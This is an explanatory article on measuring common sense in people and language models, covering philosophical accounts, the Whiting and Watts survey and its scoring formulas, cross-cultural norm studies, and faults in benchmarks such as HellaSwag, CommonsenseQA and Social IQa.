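# Whether language models can reproduce human common-sense judgements, and whose common sense they learn

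## What is common sense, and how does a language model express a judgement?

Common sense is the ordinary knowledge and judgement that people expect of one another without having to spell it out, such as that lemons are sour or that a mother is older than her child. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give machines this kind of knowledge since the 1950s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned a great deal of it from the human writing on which developers train them. Researchers usually measure how much by comparing a model's test answers with an answer key, which lists one correct answer for each question. This works well as long as everybody would give the same answer. But people disagree about many claims that each of them finds obvious, and on those claims a model that agrees with one group has to disagree with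 another.

One such claim is the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up." In an American survey, 12 of the 21 people who rated it agreed with it. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) put the same saying to 35 language models in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. One of these, Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024, disagreed with the saying but correctly predicted that most people would agree. The model sided with the minority, but that minority was nine people out of 21, and it would have been the majority if two of the other twelve had answered differently. The model was also right about what most people think, which is arguably the more useful thing to know about a saying. Whether its response was a failure of common sense depends on what common sense is, and philosophers and social scientists have given two quite different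 accounts of that.

### Obvious truths

On one account, common sense is a set of truths so plain that any competent adult can see them. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid developed this account in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785). He described common sense as the degree of judgement that we find in people with whom we can talk and do business, and said that a judge or jury can usually tell after a short conversation whether someone has it. He held that this degree of judgement is also enough to recognise first principles, the self-evident propositions from which all reasoning has to start. People believe these propositions without arguing their way to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid* quotes him as saying that they are "no sooner understood than they are believed". One first principle is that the things we distinctly perceive by our senses really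 exist.

Reid knew an objection that Lord Shaftesbury had already published. Shaftesbury described friends who kept appealing to common sense until one of them asked what it was. If the majority decides, this man complained, common sense will change as often as people do. The friends thought unquestioning obedience to a ruler was nonsense, yet a large part of Europe thought it plain sense. Reid did not think that majority agreement makes a principle true. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he took agreement across ages and nations as evidence of how human minds form beliefs, and looked for other signs as well, such as the absurdity of denying the principle. Where honest people still disagree about a first principle, Reid concluded that someone has judged wrongly, perhaps because of education or party zeal. An answer key rests on the same assumption, because any answer that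 differs from the key counts as a mistake.

The English philosopher G. E. Moore (1925) listed some of these truths in *A Defence of Common Sense*, and the list is deliberately dull. He wrote that he had a body, that it had been on or near the surface of the earth since its birth, that the earth had existed for many years before that, and that other people had lived on it. He claimed to know every item with certainty, and thought that very many other people knew the same sort of thing about themselves. He allowed that many other beliefs called common sense might be false.

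John McCarthy's conference paper *Programs with Common Sense* (1958, published 1959) brought a related idea into AI. McCarthy proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would store facts as sentences in a logical language and draw conclusions from them. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide range of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it. In his example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport, and their car is also at home. McCarthy wrote out sixteen premises, including that the home and airport are in the same county, that a person can walk within a home and drive within a county, and that whatever is at the desk is also wherever the desk is. From these, the program should deduce that the person must walk to the car and then drive to the airport. McCarthy required every premise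 except the goal and the person's current position to be something that anyone able to find their way around would already know. Otherwise, a programmer could do the program's reasoning for it by supplying facts tailored to this trip.

None of this depends on polling people's opinions, but even the facts in McCarthy's store are not known to everyone. The paper mentions that most Americans associate the number 1776 with the start of the American Revolution, whereas most people associate nothing with 3812. Someone who didn't know about 1776 would seem ill-informed in Boston but not in Jakarta.

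"Eighty percent of success is showing up" hardly counts as common sense on this account, because people can understand it without believing it. A test designer who includes it in a test with an answer key has to decide for themselves whether it is true.

### What a community takes for granted

Social scientists, by contrast, have mostly started with what people treat as settled when they deal with one another. *The Phenomenon of Common Sense and the Thinking of Alfred Schutz* explains that Schutz, a philosopher and sociologist, equated the common-sense world with the world of daily life, which people take for granted before they reflect on it. People navigate this world using what Schutz called a "stock of knowledge at hand". Gurwitsch, in *The Common-Sense World as Social Reality*, stresses that this stock is socially derived and socially approved, meaning that people get it from others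 and others vouch for it. Schutz also held that each person has a "biographically determined situation", a particular position in society, so two neighbours may not have quite the same stock of knowledge.

In his 1975 essay "Common Sense as a Cultural System", the anthropologist Clifford Geertz described common sense as centred on the community and extending well beyond practical know-how. According to the summary in Dewey and Geertz's *On Common Sense*, which pairs the essay with work by the philosopher John Dewey, common sense can also set the limits of what is possible and what is morally permissible. One community's common sense may therefore look odd to another. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense* (Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2024) separates general common sense, such as knowing that lemons are sour, from cultural common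 sense, which one group accepts and another may not. Its example is that red wedding dresses are the norm in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France.

Sociologists such as Siegwart Lindenberg have asked what common sense is for, and Nguyen and colleagues build on this kind of functional analysis. To deal with one another sensibly, people need shared knowledge about ordinary life, and they must be able to appeal to that knowledge and get the expected response. A driver who crosses on a green light relies on knowing what the lights mean, and just as much on other drivers knowing it. Common sense, on this account, consists of the beliefs that members of a community share and expect one another to hold.

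The choice between the two accounts changes what counts as success. If common sense is a stock of truths, a tester compares a model's answers with the truth. If it is what a community takes for granted, the tester has to ask the community. The choice makes no difference for lemons, but it matters when a whole community is mistaken. If everyone in a village believed that the sun went round the earth, a model that agreed with them would pass a test of shared belief but fail a test of truth. The choice also matters for claims on which people disagree. A tester using an answer key must count nine of the twenty-one respondents as wrong about showing up, while a tester running a survey can simply report 57 percent agreement.

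Asking the community cannot reveal a popular error because, as Nguyen and colleagues accept, what is "true" under their method depends entirely on what people articulate as true. Somebody still has to choose the community, too, which is roughly what Shaftesbury's friend was complaining about.

### Facts, norms and other people's beliefs

Everyday claims are also of different kinds, and agreement does not mean the same thing for all of them. Nguyen and colleagues call claims that describe the world, such as "Hot things will burn you", positive, and claims that prescribe conduct, such as "Treat others how you want them to treat you", normative. Experience can correct a description, but no experiment would refute the golden rule, and neither would a survey in which most people rejected it. The saying about success is harder to classify. It is worded as a description and includes a percentage,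 but nobody has measured success in percentages, and many people who agree with it are probably endorsing advice. The researchers had online participants label each statement as positive or normative and, separately, as fact or opinion, so people may also disagree about which statements are facts and which are opinions.

Knowledge is also distinct from reasoning, as the trip to the airport shows. Someone may know that plants cannot survive without light, but to conclude that the fern in the cupboard is going to die, they have to combine that with the fact that the cupboard is dark. A program may fail to reach this conclusion because it lacks a fact or because it doesn't make the connection. A test that only measures agreement with short statements will mostly detect missing knowledge.

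Holding a belief is different from knowing that others hold it, and the survey asked about both: "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Do you think most other people would agree with this statement?" A vegetarian in a town of meat-eaters can consistently disagree with a statement in favor of eating meat and think most others would agree with it. Claude 3 Opus likewise answered no and then yes to the statement about showing up. The models' answers to the two questions differed about 10 percent of the time, mostly on aphorisms. The researchers deliberately left "other people" undefined. An American respondent presumably thinks of other Americans, but it is much less clear which population a model's answer refers to.

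### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers set the function's internal numbers, called parameters, in a first stage called pretraining. A training program feeds the model passages from a huge collection of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After many such adjustments, the parameters reflect many regularities of human writing, including everyday facts. McCarthy had expected to type such facts in, but nobody does this for a language model.

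Shen and colleagues point out that people often leave common sense unspoken and unwritten because they assume others already share it. This makes text a slightly odd source of common sense, but most current models still learn it directly from pretraining.

A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining. It continues text. Given a survey question, it may produce an answer or another survey question, because both are common in documents that contain survey questions. Developers turn the base model into an assistant by post-training, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, on people's ratings of its answers, and often on written rules. Post-training can change which answers a model tends to give as well as how it phrases them. All 35 models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues had gone through some form of post-training.

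To get a judgement out of such a model, the researchers asked for a reply that starts with "yes" or "no" and looked at the probabilities of those two tokens. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.06, with the remaining 0.40 spread over every other way of starting a reply. The researchers discard the remainder and rescale:

probability of "yes" = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90

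When the researchers need a single verdict, they take the model's more likely answer, so probabilities of 0.90 and 0.51 for "agree" both count as agreement. For other purposes, they treat the probability as the share of simulated respondents who agree, so 0.90 stands for 900 out of 1,000. These respondents' answers are repeated samples from one model.

An ordinary chat also uses sampling. The software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. For several models, including Claude 3 and GPT-5, Nguyen and colleagues asked the same question many times and counted the answers instead of reading off the probabilities. They asked the questions about agreement and about other people in separate chats, so that one answer could not influence the other.

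A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. If p is the rescaled probability of "yes" at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T the odds of "yes" against "no" become (p / (1 − p)) raised to the power 1/T. A "yes" that comes up 70 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 comes up about 84 percent of the time at 0.5 and about 60 percent at 2. The share of simulated respondents who agree therefore depends partly on the temperature the operator chooses. The researchers kept it at 1, the default.

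Reading probabilities as shares of people raises a deeper problem. When 57 percent of people agree with a saying, each of them may be quite sure of their own answer, whereas a probability of 0.57 describes a single system that could answer either way. Nguyen and colleagues concede that no theory guarantees that the two match, and base their assumption on earlier studies in which models approximated public opinion fairly well. The results can be peculiar. On the claim "Experience is imperative to run a country", 95 percent of the respondents simulated with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, agreed, but only 40 percent expected others to agree. Among the people who rated the claim, 86 percent agreed and 95 percent expected others to agree.

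The probabilities also depend on the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A prompt can assign a role, for instance by asking the model to answer as a retired farmer in Kenya. The role affects the answer because the training text comes from many different writers, and a good prediction of the next words depends on who is writing. Subtler cues may work in the same way. Shen and colleagues suggest that a question in Japanese about which side of the road people drive on should make "left" a more likely answer, because the person asking probably lives in Japan.

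When the prompt gives it no role, a post-trained model answers as the assistant its developers made, and it may lean towards what the user seems to want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Nguyen and colleagues tried several wordings of the role on some GPT models and judged that the models were probably answering independently rather than guessing the user's opinion, though they admit the two are hard to tell apart.

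When researchers say that a model "believes" lemons are sour, they mean that, under a given prompt and given settings, it puts more probability on agreeing than on disagreeing. The word implies no conviction or experience, and Nguyen and colleagues explicitly make no claim about a psychological mechanism behind the answers. It is reasonable to expect the answer to stay the same when the wording changes. When Shen and colleagues paraphrased their prompts, changed the answer words and switched the order of the options, the results for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 varied by 0.05 on average. This suggests that the overall results are stable, but it is weaker evidence about any single claim, because answers that flip in opposite directions can cancel out in the average.

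## How much common sense do people share?

The 21 ratings of "Eighty percent of success is showing up" come from a much larger survey, which Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania published in January 2024 as *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*. People often define common sense as what all sensible people know, and then recognise sensible people by their common sense. Because this is circular, Whiting and Watts made no assumption about who is sensible. They collected 4,407 short claims that somebody had treated as obvious or hoped to make seem obvious, put them to 2,046 people, and measured how much those people agreed.

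The claims came from seven kinds of source:

| Source | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Online participants, given an area of knowledge | 832 | "5 is a lot bigger than 1." |
| Aphorisms from books | 709 | "A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone." |
| ATOMIC, a collection of everyday inferences made for AI research | 697 | "If max accepts the job then max intends to to be employed." |
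| Political campaign emails | 668 | "Partisan politics and the democrats have held up real change." |
| Online participants, completing a sentence | 630 | "If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat." |
| ConceptNet, a database of general knowledge used in AI | 581 | "A ball is round." |
| News media | 290 | "Children should not be taught to be ashamed of their own skin color." |

Nguyen and colleagues, who reused the data, report that the researchers recruited 2,141 people in September 2022 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All but ten were in the United States. The researchers kept the 2,046 who had taken two psychological tests and said they had answered honestly. Each person rated 50 claims picked at random, and about 23 people rated each claim. According to Liu (2024), in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of reading-group slides on the paper,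 participants answered the two questions about their own opinion and other people's, chose a reason for each answer from a list, and said whether they considered the claim common sense.

### Scoring a claim

A claim's score combines consensus, which is how far the raters are from an even split, with awareness, which is how accurately they predict the majority's answer. If d is the share of raters who agree with the claim, then:

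consensus = 2 × |d − 0.5|

awareness = share of raters who correctly predict the majority's answer

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed with it, so the share who agreed, d, is 0.864. Consensus is twice the distance between d and 0.5, which is 2 × 0.364 = 0.73. Twenty-one of the 22 correctly expected most people to agree, so awareness is 0.95. The square root of 0.73 × 0.95 is 0.83, so the claim is 83 percent commonsensical.

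Consensus does not depend on whether the majority accepts or rejects a claim. A claim scores 20 percent whether 60 percent of people accept it or 60 percent reject it, and a claim that everybody rejects can score 100 percent. In that case, the common-sense view is presumably that the claim is false.

The square root of the product is the geometric mean, which gives claims that do well on only one measure a lower score than an ordinary average would. If raters split evenly on a claim but all expect most people to agree, the claim gets 0 percent for consensus and 100 percent for predicting the majority, because an exact tie counts as a majority in favour. An ordinary average would give it 50 percent, but the geometric mean gives it 0. The saying about showing up has a consensus of only 14 percent, so it could not have scored above 38 percent even if all 21 raters had predicted the majority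 correctly.

The median claim scored 70 percent. A claim that 80 percent of raters accept, and that 80 percent expect others to accept, has a consensus of 60 percent and a score of 69 percent. A claim can therefore get a fairly typical score even if one person in five rejects it.

Most claims had higher awareness than consensus. The formulas alone can produce such a gap, so it doesn't show that people know each other's opinions better than they share them. If all the raters in the last example assumed that others thought as they did, awareness would be 80 percent and consensus would still be 60.

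A press article reposted as *Common sense is not actually very common* also reports that about 44 percent of the claims passed a threshold of 75 percent, and only 6.6 percent passed the strictest threshold. The article describes these thresholds as shares of respondents. Liu's slides apply them to the commonsensicality score, which fits better with a median of 70 percent.

Plain factual claims about the physical world scored highest. Nguyen and colleagues report that claims labelled as facts, such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church", scored 9 points higher on average than opinions such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". Literal statements also scored higher than figures of speech. Liu lists technology, natural science and geography among the highest-scoring subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the lowest.

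Claims that participants wrote for the researchers scored higher than claims taken from emails, news and books. So the claims people give when asked for examples of common sense differ from the ones they call common sense in an argument. This is not very surprising, since a campaign writer has a reason to present a disputed claim as obvious.

People's average prediction of how much others would agree was almost exactly right for technical claims, but people systematically overestimated agreement on religious claims, according to *How "Common" is Common Sense?*, a project page from Whiting and Watts's laboratory, CSSLab.

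### Scoring a person

A person's score combines the same two measures for the 50 claims they rated. Consensus is the share of those claims on which their answer matches the majority's. Awareness is the share on which they correctly predict the majority's answer, whether or not they agree with it. Someone who agrees with the majority on 40 claims and correctly predicts its answer on 42 scores √(0.80 × 0.84), or 82 percent.

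The median person scored 79 percent. This can't be compared directly with the scores for claims, because the two scales have different starting points. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score around 50 percent, whereas an evenly split claim scores 0. Each rater's own vote also counts towards the majority, which raises everyone's score slightly.

Whiting and Watts then looked for traits that predict a high score. One was social perceptiveness, which they measured with the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, where people judge from photographs of eyes what someone is thinking or feeling. Another was performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Age, gender, education, income and politics made little difference. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that "each person's idea of common sense may be uniquely their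 own".

Democrats and Republicans could still believe different things despite having similar consensus scores, because the score counts how often a person departs from the majority but not on which claims. Suppose two people rate the same 50 claims and each sides with the majority on 40. Their scores are identical, but they agree on all 50 claims if they depart from the majority on the same ten, and disagree on 20 if they depart on none of the same claims.

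The survey was also poorly suited to finding political differences. Only 15 percent of the claims came from campaign emails, so a typical participant saw seven or eight of these, mixed in with claims about unrelated things such as round balls. Even a strong partisan pattern in those answers would have had a limited effect on the total. To find out whether groups hold different beliefs, a researcher would have to compare their answers claim by claim.

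### Sharing many beliefs at once

A high average score does not show whether the same people agree with one another across many claims. Whiting and Watts introduced a second measure, pq common sense, to capture this. For a given p and q, a population has pq common sense if at least a share p of its members give the same responses to at least a share q of the claims.

The invented grid below has four people and four claims. The first word in each cell is the person's own answer and the second is what they expect most others to say.

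| | A ball is round | Accountants are good at maths | Success is mostly showing up | Only travel with people you love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, no |
| Ben | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, yes | no, no |
| Chloe | yes, yes | yes, yes | no, yes | yes, no |
| Dev | yes, yes | no, yes | yes, yes | no, no |

All four people give the same response about the ball, so p is 100 percent when q is 25 percent (one claim out of four). Ana, Ben and Chloe also match on the accountants, and no larger group matches on any two claims. At most two people match on any three claims, and no two people match on all four. As q rises from 25 to 100 percent, p falls from 100 to 25 percent, even though three of the four claims have a clear majority.

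The real grid has 2,046 rows and 4,407 columns, or about nine million cells, and the participants had filled in only about 1 percent of them. Whiting and Watts predicted the rest with a multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for assigning probabilities to several possible outcomes. According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, they trained the model on the actual ratings to predict which of the four combinations of answers a person would give to a claim, using information about the person, such as demographics, and about the claim, such as its subject and whether it was a fact or an opinion. The researchers then ran a search algorithm to find groups of people who matched on whole sets of claims. Because the search is laborious, they ran it on a sample of 50 claims chosen to cover the range from low to high commonsensicality.

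Most of the groups had few people or few claims. Liu reports that about 8 percent of people shared a quarter of the claims, and almost none shared half. The true figures may be lower, because the prediction model tended to overestimate agreement, probably because it used only a few facts about each person and so missed many of their quirks.

These numbers are compatible with a great deal of overlap between any two people, because the measure is strict. It requires agreement on every claim in a set. Suppose that 90 percent of people give the most common response to each of 25 claims, and that their departures are unrelated. Only about 7 percent will give the most common response to all 25, although any two people would still agree about most of the claims. The measure also combines both questions, so in the grid, Ana and Ben would not match on a claim that both accepted if only one of them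 expected others to accept it. The result does rule out a large set of beliefs that nearly everybody holds in full, but such overlap between two people is probably enough for most conversations.

### What the figures depend on

Some of the measured disagreement may come from the yes-or-no format. Two people who both think a claim is true in most cases may still give different answers. The format can also hide disagreement, since a hesitant yes and a confident yes count the same. Other disagreement may arise because people interpret a claim differently. For example, they can't judge whether Alex will poke the bat without knowing something about Alex and, ideally, whether the bat is an animal. Some claims from ATOMIC are also barely grammatical.

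Each claim had few raters, so its individual score is uncertain, although averages over hundreds of claims are much more reliable. If a claim divided the whole population in half, 23 randomly chosen raters would produce an average consensus of 17 percent by chance. If 95 percent of the population accepted a claim, all 23 raters would accept it about three times in ten, so many people probably reject some of the "unanimous" claims. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly divided the participants into random halves, the claims' scores in one half correlated with those in the other at only 0.60.

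The choice of claims matters even more for the overall level of agreement. News, campaign emails and aphorisms make up 38 percent of the collection. If the claims had instead been Moore's truisms, such as that the earth has existed for many years, common sense would have appeared nearly universal. No agreed list of everything that might be common sense exists from which to draw a fair sample, so the median of 70 percent describes this collection and is not a measure of how much common sense Americans share in general. The finding that facts score higher than opinions depends less on the mix, because it compares claims within the collection.

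The participants were not representative of Americans either. About 80 percent were white, 62 percent had at least a four-year degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. Later in 2024 the researchers opened a version of the survey to the public, and Gardiner, writing for their laboratory, reported more than 100,000 visitors in a week. The public version could provide many more ratings per claim, but people who choose to test their common sense online are not a random sample of any population.

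### Acting on what others seem to believe

Whiting and Watts count awareness as half of common sense. It matters in practice because, as psychologists had already found, people's behaviour depends partly on what they think others believe. *Culture as Common Sense* (Zou et al., 2009) argued that culture influences people largely through this perceived consensus. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for the influence of culture in personal values, with mixed success. For instance, Japanese and American participants differed in their social judgements, but reviews of the evidence found no reliable difference in how collectivist their own values were.

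In three studies comparing countries, the psychologists tested possible explanations for established cultural differences. The studies covered, in turn, people's reasons for complying with requests, whom or what they hold responsible for events, and how they imagine events could have gone differently. In each case, perceived consensus explained the difference as much as personal views did. Such comparisons cannot rule out that some other trait was responsible, so the fourth study was an experiment. The psychologists reminded people who belonged to two cultures of one of them, and the participants' judgements then followed what they took to be the consensus in that culture.

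People can be wrong about what their own group thinks, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Zou and colleagues describe research finding that white Americans in the 1960s overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. The error was largest among those whose social circles were entirely white. The proposed explanation is that people talking within their own group fall back on familiar, traditional ideas, and their listeners take this as a sign of personal conviction. Private beliefs can therefore change well before anyone notices.

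The commonsensicality formula handles such cases reasonably well. Suppose 70 percent of a town's residents privately reject an old custom, but only 40 percent realise that most people reject it. Consensus and awareness are both 40 percent, and so is the score. An opinion poll would show a clear majority against the custom, but residents could not yet rely on one another to share that view.

People may also know a norm and decide against it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) asked participants about situations in which a cultural expectation conflicted with a personal preference, and recorded the perceived norm separately from the participant's own choice. Participants disagreed most about situations set in their own country, where they often recognised what was expected but were more willing to choose the personal option. They agreed most about countries culturally close to their own. Familiarity seems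 to make a norm feel more negotiable, so outsiders may think a community's common sense is firmer than its members do.

### Beyond one American sample

No comparable study has scored all 4,407 claims around the world, but there is good evidence on everyday norms. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies to rate how appropriate each of 15 ordinary behaviours would be in each of ten situations, giving 150 norms. Societies whose morality put more weight on care and liberty were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour considered vulgar, but less permissive about behaviour with bad consequences for others in a particular situation. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, norms had generally loosened but had tightened for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviours,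 so a list of a society's common sense can go out of date within a generation.

These samples were not representative. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), which uses the same survey, reports that students made up 70 percent of the samples on average and that the average age was 28. It also reports correlations between three measures of values in the survey and nationally representative data, including data from the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of moral, social and political beliefs in about 100 countries. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.85 across 70 or more societies, so the students seem to reflect differences between countries fairly well, although they may be more permissive than older people in every country.

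National averages can also hide differences within a country. *Common to Whom?* (2026) compared answers to 515 questions about everyday culture in five regions of India. Even within a region, answers often showed no consensus. The east had a consensus on 54 percent of the questions and the west on 69 percent. All five regions had a usable answer to 132 questions, and they gave the same answer to only 52 (39 percent). As in the American survey, agreement depended heavily on the subject. Agreement across all regions was most common for traffic and transport, where many rules are national, and rarest for festivals and rituals.

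## What do scores on common-sense tests show?

Unlike Whiting and Watts, the designers of common-sense tests for AI usually decide which answers are right. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the answer in the key. These items come from four well-known English-language tests:

| Test | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big." Which of them was too big? | the trophy; the suitcase |
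| CommonsenseQA | "What are people likely to do when an unexpected decent outcome occurs?" | thank god; talk to each other; experience pain; hatred; kill each other |
| HellaSwag | A bearded man talks to the camera and pulls faces. What does he do next? | picks up a razor and shaves; eats on a ladder while talking; wipes someone's face and leads into a man playing another person's flute; shows himself scrubbing the floor |
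| PIQA | How can you separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle? | squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go; press the bottle against the yolk and keep pushing |

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, explain that the Winograd format was hard for earlier programs because knowing which words tend to occur together is little help. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, although the rest of the sentence stays the same. In the HellaSwag item, taken from the paper that introduced the test (*HellaSwag*, 2019), the right answer is the razor. In the PIQA item, it is letting go of the squeezed bottle, which sucks up the yolk. The CommonsenseQA item is harder to settle, because thanking God and talking to each other both seem reasonable.

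### Making and scoring a test

According to *BenchMarker* (2026), paid online workers wrote CommonsenseQA, PIQA and Social IQa, a test about social situations. For CommonsenseQA, they started from relations in ConceptNet, one of the databases from which Whiting and Watts took their claims, and a second person approved each answer. For Social IQa, five people voted. Some of the answers counted as correct therefore rest on the opinions of two people.

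HellaSwag uses the beginnings of video captions and how-to articles, with the real continuation as the right answer. An early GPT model wrote the wrong endings, and the designers kept those that a language model rated as plausible but people found nonsensical. Human reviewers then checked the result.

A tester can show a model all the options and ask for the number of the best one. Small models often fail to follow such instructions, so testers usually attach each option to the question in turn and look at the probabilities that the model gives to the option's tokens. They choose the option with the highest average log-likelihood:

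average log-likelihood = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the option's n tokens. Averaging the log probabilities can change which option is chosen. Suppose one option has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another has two with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. The products are 0.04 and 0.06, so the second option would be chosen without averaging. The averages, using natural logarithms, are −1.07 and −1.41, so the first is chosen.

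The testing method affects scores. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found that Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 84 percent on HellaSwag when its answers were picked by average log-likelihood, and 92 percent when it could see all the options.

When HellaSwag came out in 2019, people scored about 95 percent on it and the best models scored less than 50 percent. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already questioned whether systems that did well on the Winograd challenge and on SWAG, HellaSwag's predecessor, had common sense. Models' scores on HellaSwag rose quickly, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included the test in a leaderboard that thousands of people used to choose between models.

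Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. They have at most a few points left to gain on HellaSwag, so their scores barely distinguish them. Researchers still use such tests on smaller models. In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans ran four such tests on 23 models whose parameters anyone can download (*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*).

### Checking the keys

The computer scientist Ernest Davis surveyed 139 common-sense tests, more than a hundred of them text-based, in *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2023). Chizhov and colleagues report that he found poor-quality items were common. Common sense may also be harder to test with clear questions than school subjects are. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a classifier built on the small model GPT-4o-mini flagged unclear questions or options in 18.4 percent of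 CommonsenseQA, compared with 2.8 percent of MMLU, a test of academic subjects. Such a flag is only a reason to look more closely, and several teams have done so by asking people.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, took 125 questions each from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA and split them into 1,000 pairs of a question and one answer. Five people rated each pair from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated two answers to the same question, so raters could not compare answers. In both tests, the answer with the highest average rating differed from the one in the key for 22.4 percent of the questions, so a model that always chose the raters' favourite would have scored only 77.6 percent. In one of these questions, Ash redeems themselves by retaking a failed test, and the task is to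 choose how Ash will feel. "Proud" had the highest average rating at 4.8, followed by "relieved" at 4.2 and "accomplished" at 3.6, but "proud" is not the answer in the key.

This doesn't mean that a fifth of the keyed answers are wrong, because with five ratings per answer, a small lead can be due to chance. When other participants saw all the options together, the majority's choice matched the key for more than 87 percent of the questions. But when the researchers read the mismatched questions, they found that many were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit, whereas most of a random sample of the other questions had no prominent problem. On Social IQa, GPT-4 agreed with the key on 54 percent of the mismatched questions and 90 percent of the others, while people agreed with it on 71 and 94 percent.

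Kejriwal and colleagues studied how much a score depends on who supplies the labels. Three researchers and three doctoral students answered 2,379 prompts about a trip abroad, a camping holiday, bad weather and a dental cleaning. Separately, 244 online workers judged whether 2,000 short sentences, such as "He drinks milk", were plausible, with five judgements per sentence. The analysis follows *Noise* (2021), a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein on why professionals such as judges reach different decisions in the same case. One of its measures, level noise, is the standard deviation of the annotators' average labels. If three people mark 50, 55 and 60 percent of the same sentences as plausible, level noise is about 4 percentage points. Another, pattern noise, measures disagreement that depends on the question.

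Both kinds of noise appeared in both groups. They could change estimates of human performance by almost 10 percent and of ChatGPT's by more than 4 percent, so a model's lead of two or three points may come from the choice of annotators. The book defines noise as "variability in judgments that should be identical". That definition fits two judges sentencing the same defendant, but it is less obvious that two people should judge everyday life identically.

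Agreement with the answer key is lower still on social and moral questions. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine tests and had 117 people rate the possible answers on sliders from 0 to 100. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7 percent of the time. Agreement was 88 percent for simple ethical questions, 68 percent for Social IQa and 45 percent for a test of whether remarks are supportive, where guessing would give 50. Participants rated the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, but it is labelled "unsupportive". The researchers chose tests of subjective matters, so the average doesn't apply to questions like the one about the trophy and the suitcase.

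### Answering without the question

Chizhov and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. Claude flagged ungrammatical prompts in 40 percent of the questions and at least one nonsensical wrong answer in 85 percent. It rejected the answer marked correct in only 3.7 percent, but judged another option just as good in 21 percent. That last figure is hard to reconcile with human scores of about 95 percent, because if a fifth of the questions had two equally good answers, someone choosing between them at random would lose about ten points. Claude may have judged too many answers equally good, or people may have recognised the real endings by their style.

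The researchers then removed the questions and showed models only the answers. On average, 68 percent of the models' choices stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 got 70 percent right without the questions, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The shaving item suggests how this is possible, since a reader can doubt the ending with another person's flute without knowing what came before. The questions still mattered, because Qwen's score rose to 92 percent when it could read them. But a good part of its score came from telling sensible text from bad text, which is a much more modest skill than working out what happens next.

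To reduce these problems, the team cut HellaSwag to 1,525 questions, about 15 percent of the original, to make GoldenSwag. They dropped questions with faulty text or disputed answers, questions whose options differed too much in length, and questions that at least seven of ten models could answer from the options alone. Small models then scored below chance when they saw only the options. This was likely because the last filter had removed many of the questions that these same models got right. A fairer check would use models that played no part in the filtering.

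### Why people disagree with a key

Some test items are faulty because of carelessness. In one Social IQa item that Palta and colleagues reprint, Skylar goes back to check that the stove is off, and the question is what Skylar needs to do before this. The options are "anxious", "good" and "needed to have turned on the toaster". None of them works, so the answer key is wrong whichever option it lists, and would be wrong in any culture. The item should be corrected or removed.

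Ambiguous questions leave out information the reader needs. Another item says that Robin saw what a mess Aubrey was and changed her into clean clothes, and asks for a description of Robin. The options include "a kind caretaker" and "a reliable friend". Palta and colleagues point out that the answer depends on how the two are related. "Caretaker" sounds right if Aubrey is two years old, and "friend" if she is an adult who has had too much to drink. People who choose different answers may have the same beliefs about toddlers and drunk friends, and would probably agree if the question gave Aubrey's age.

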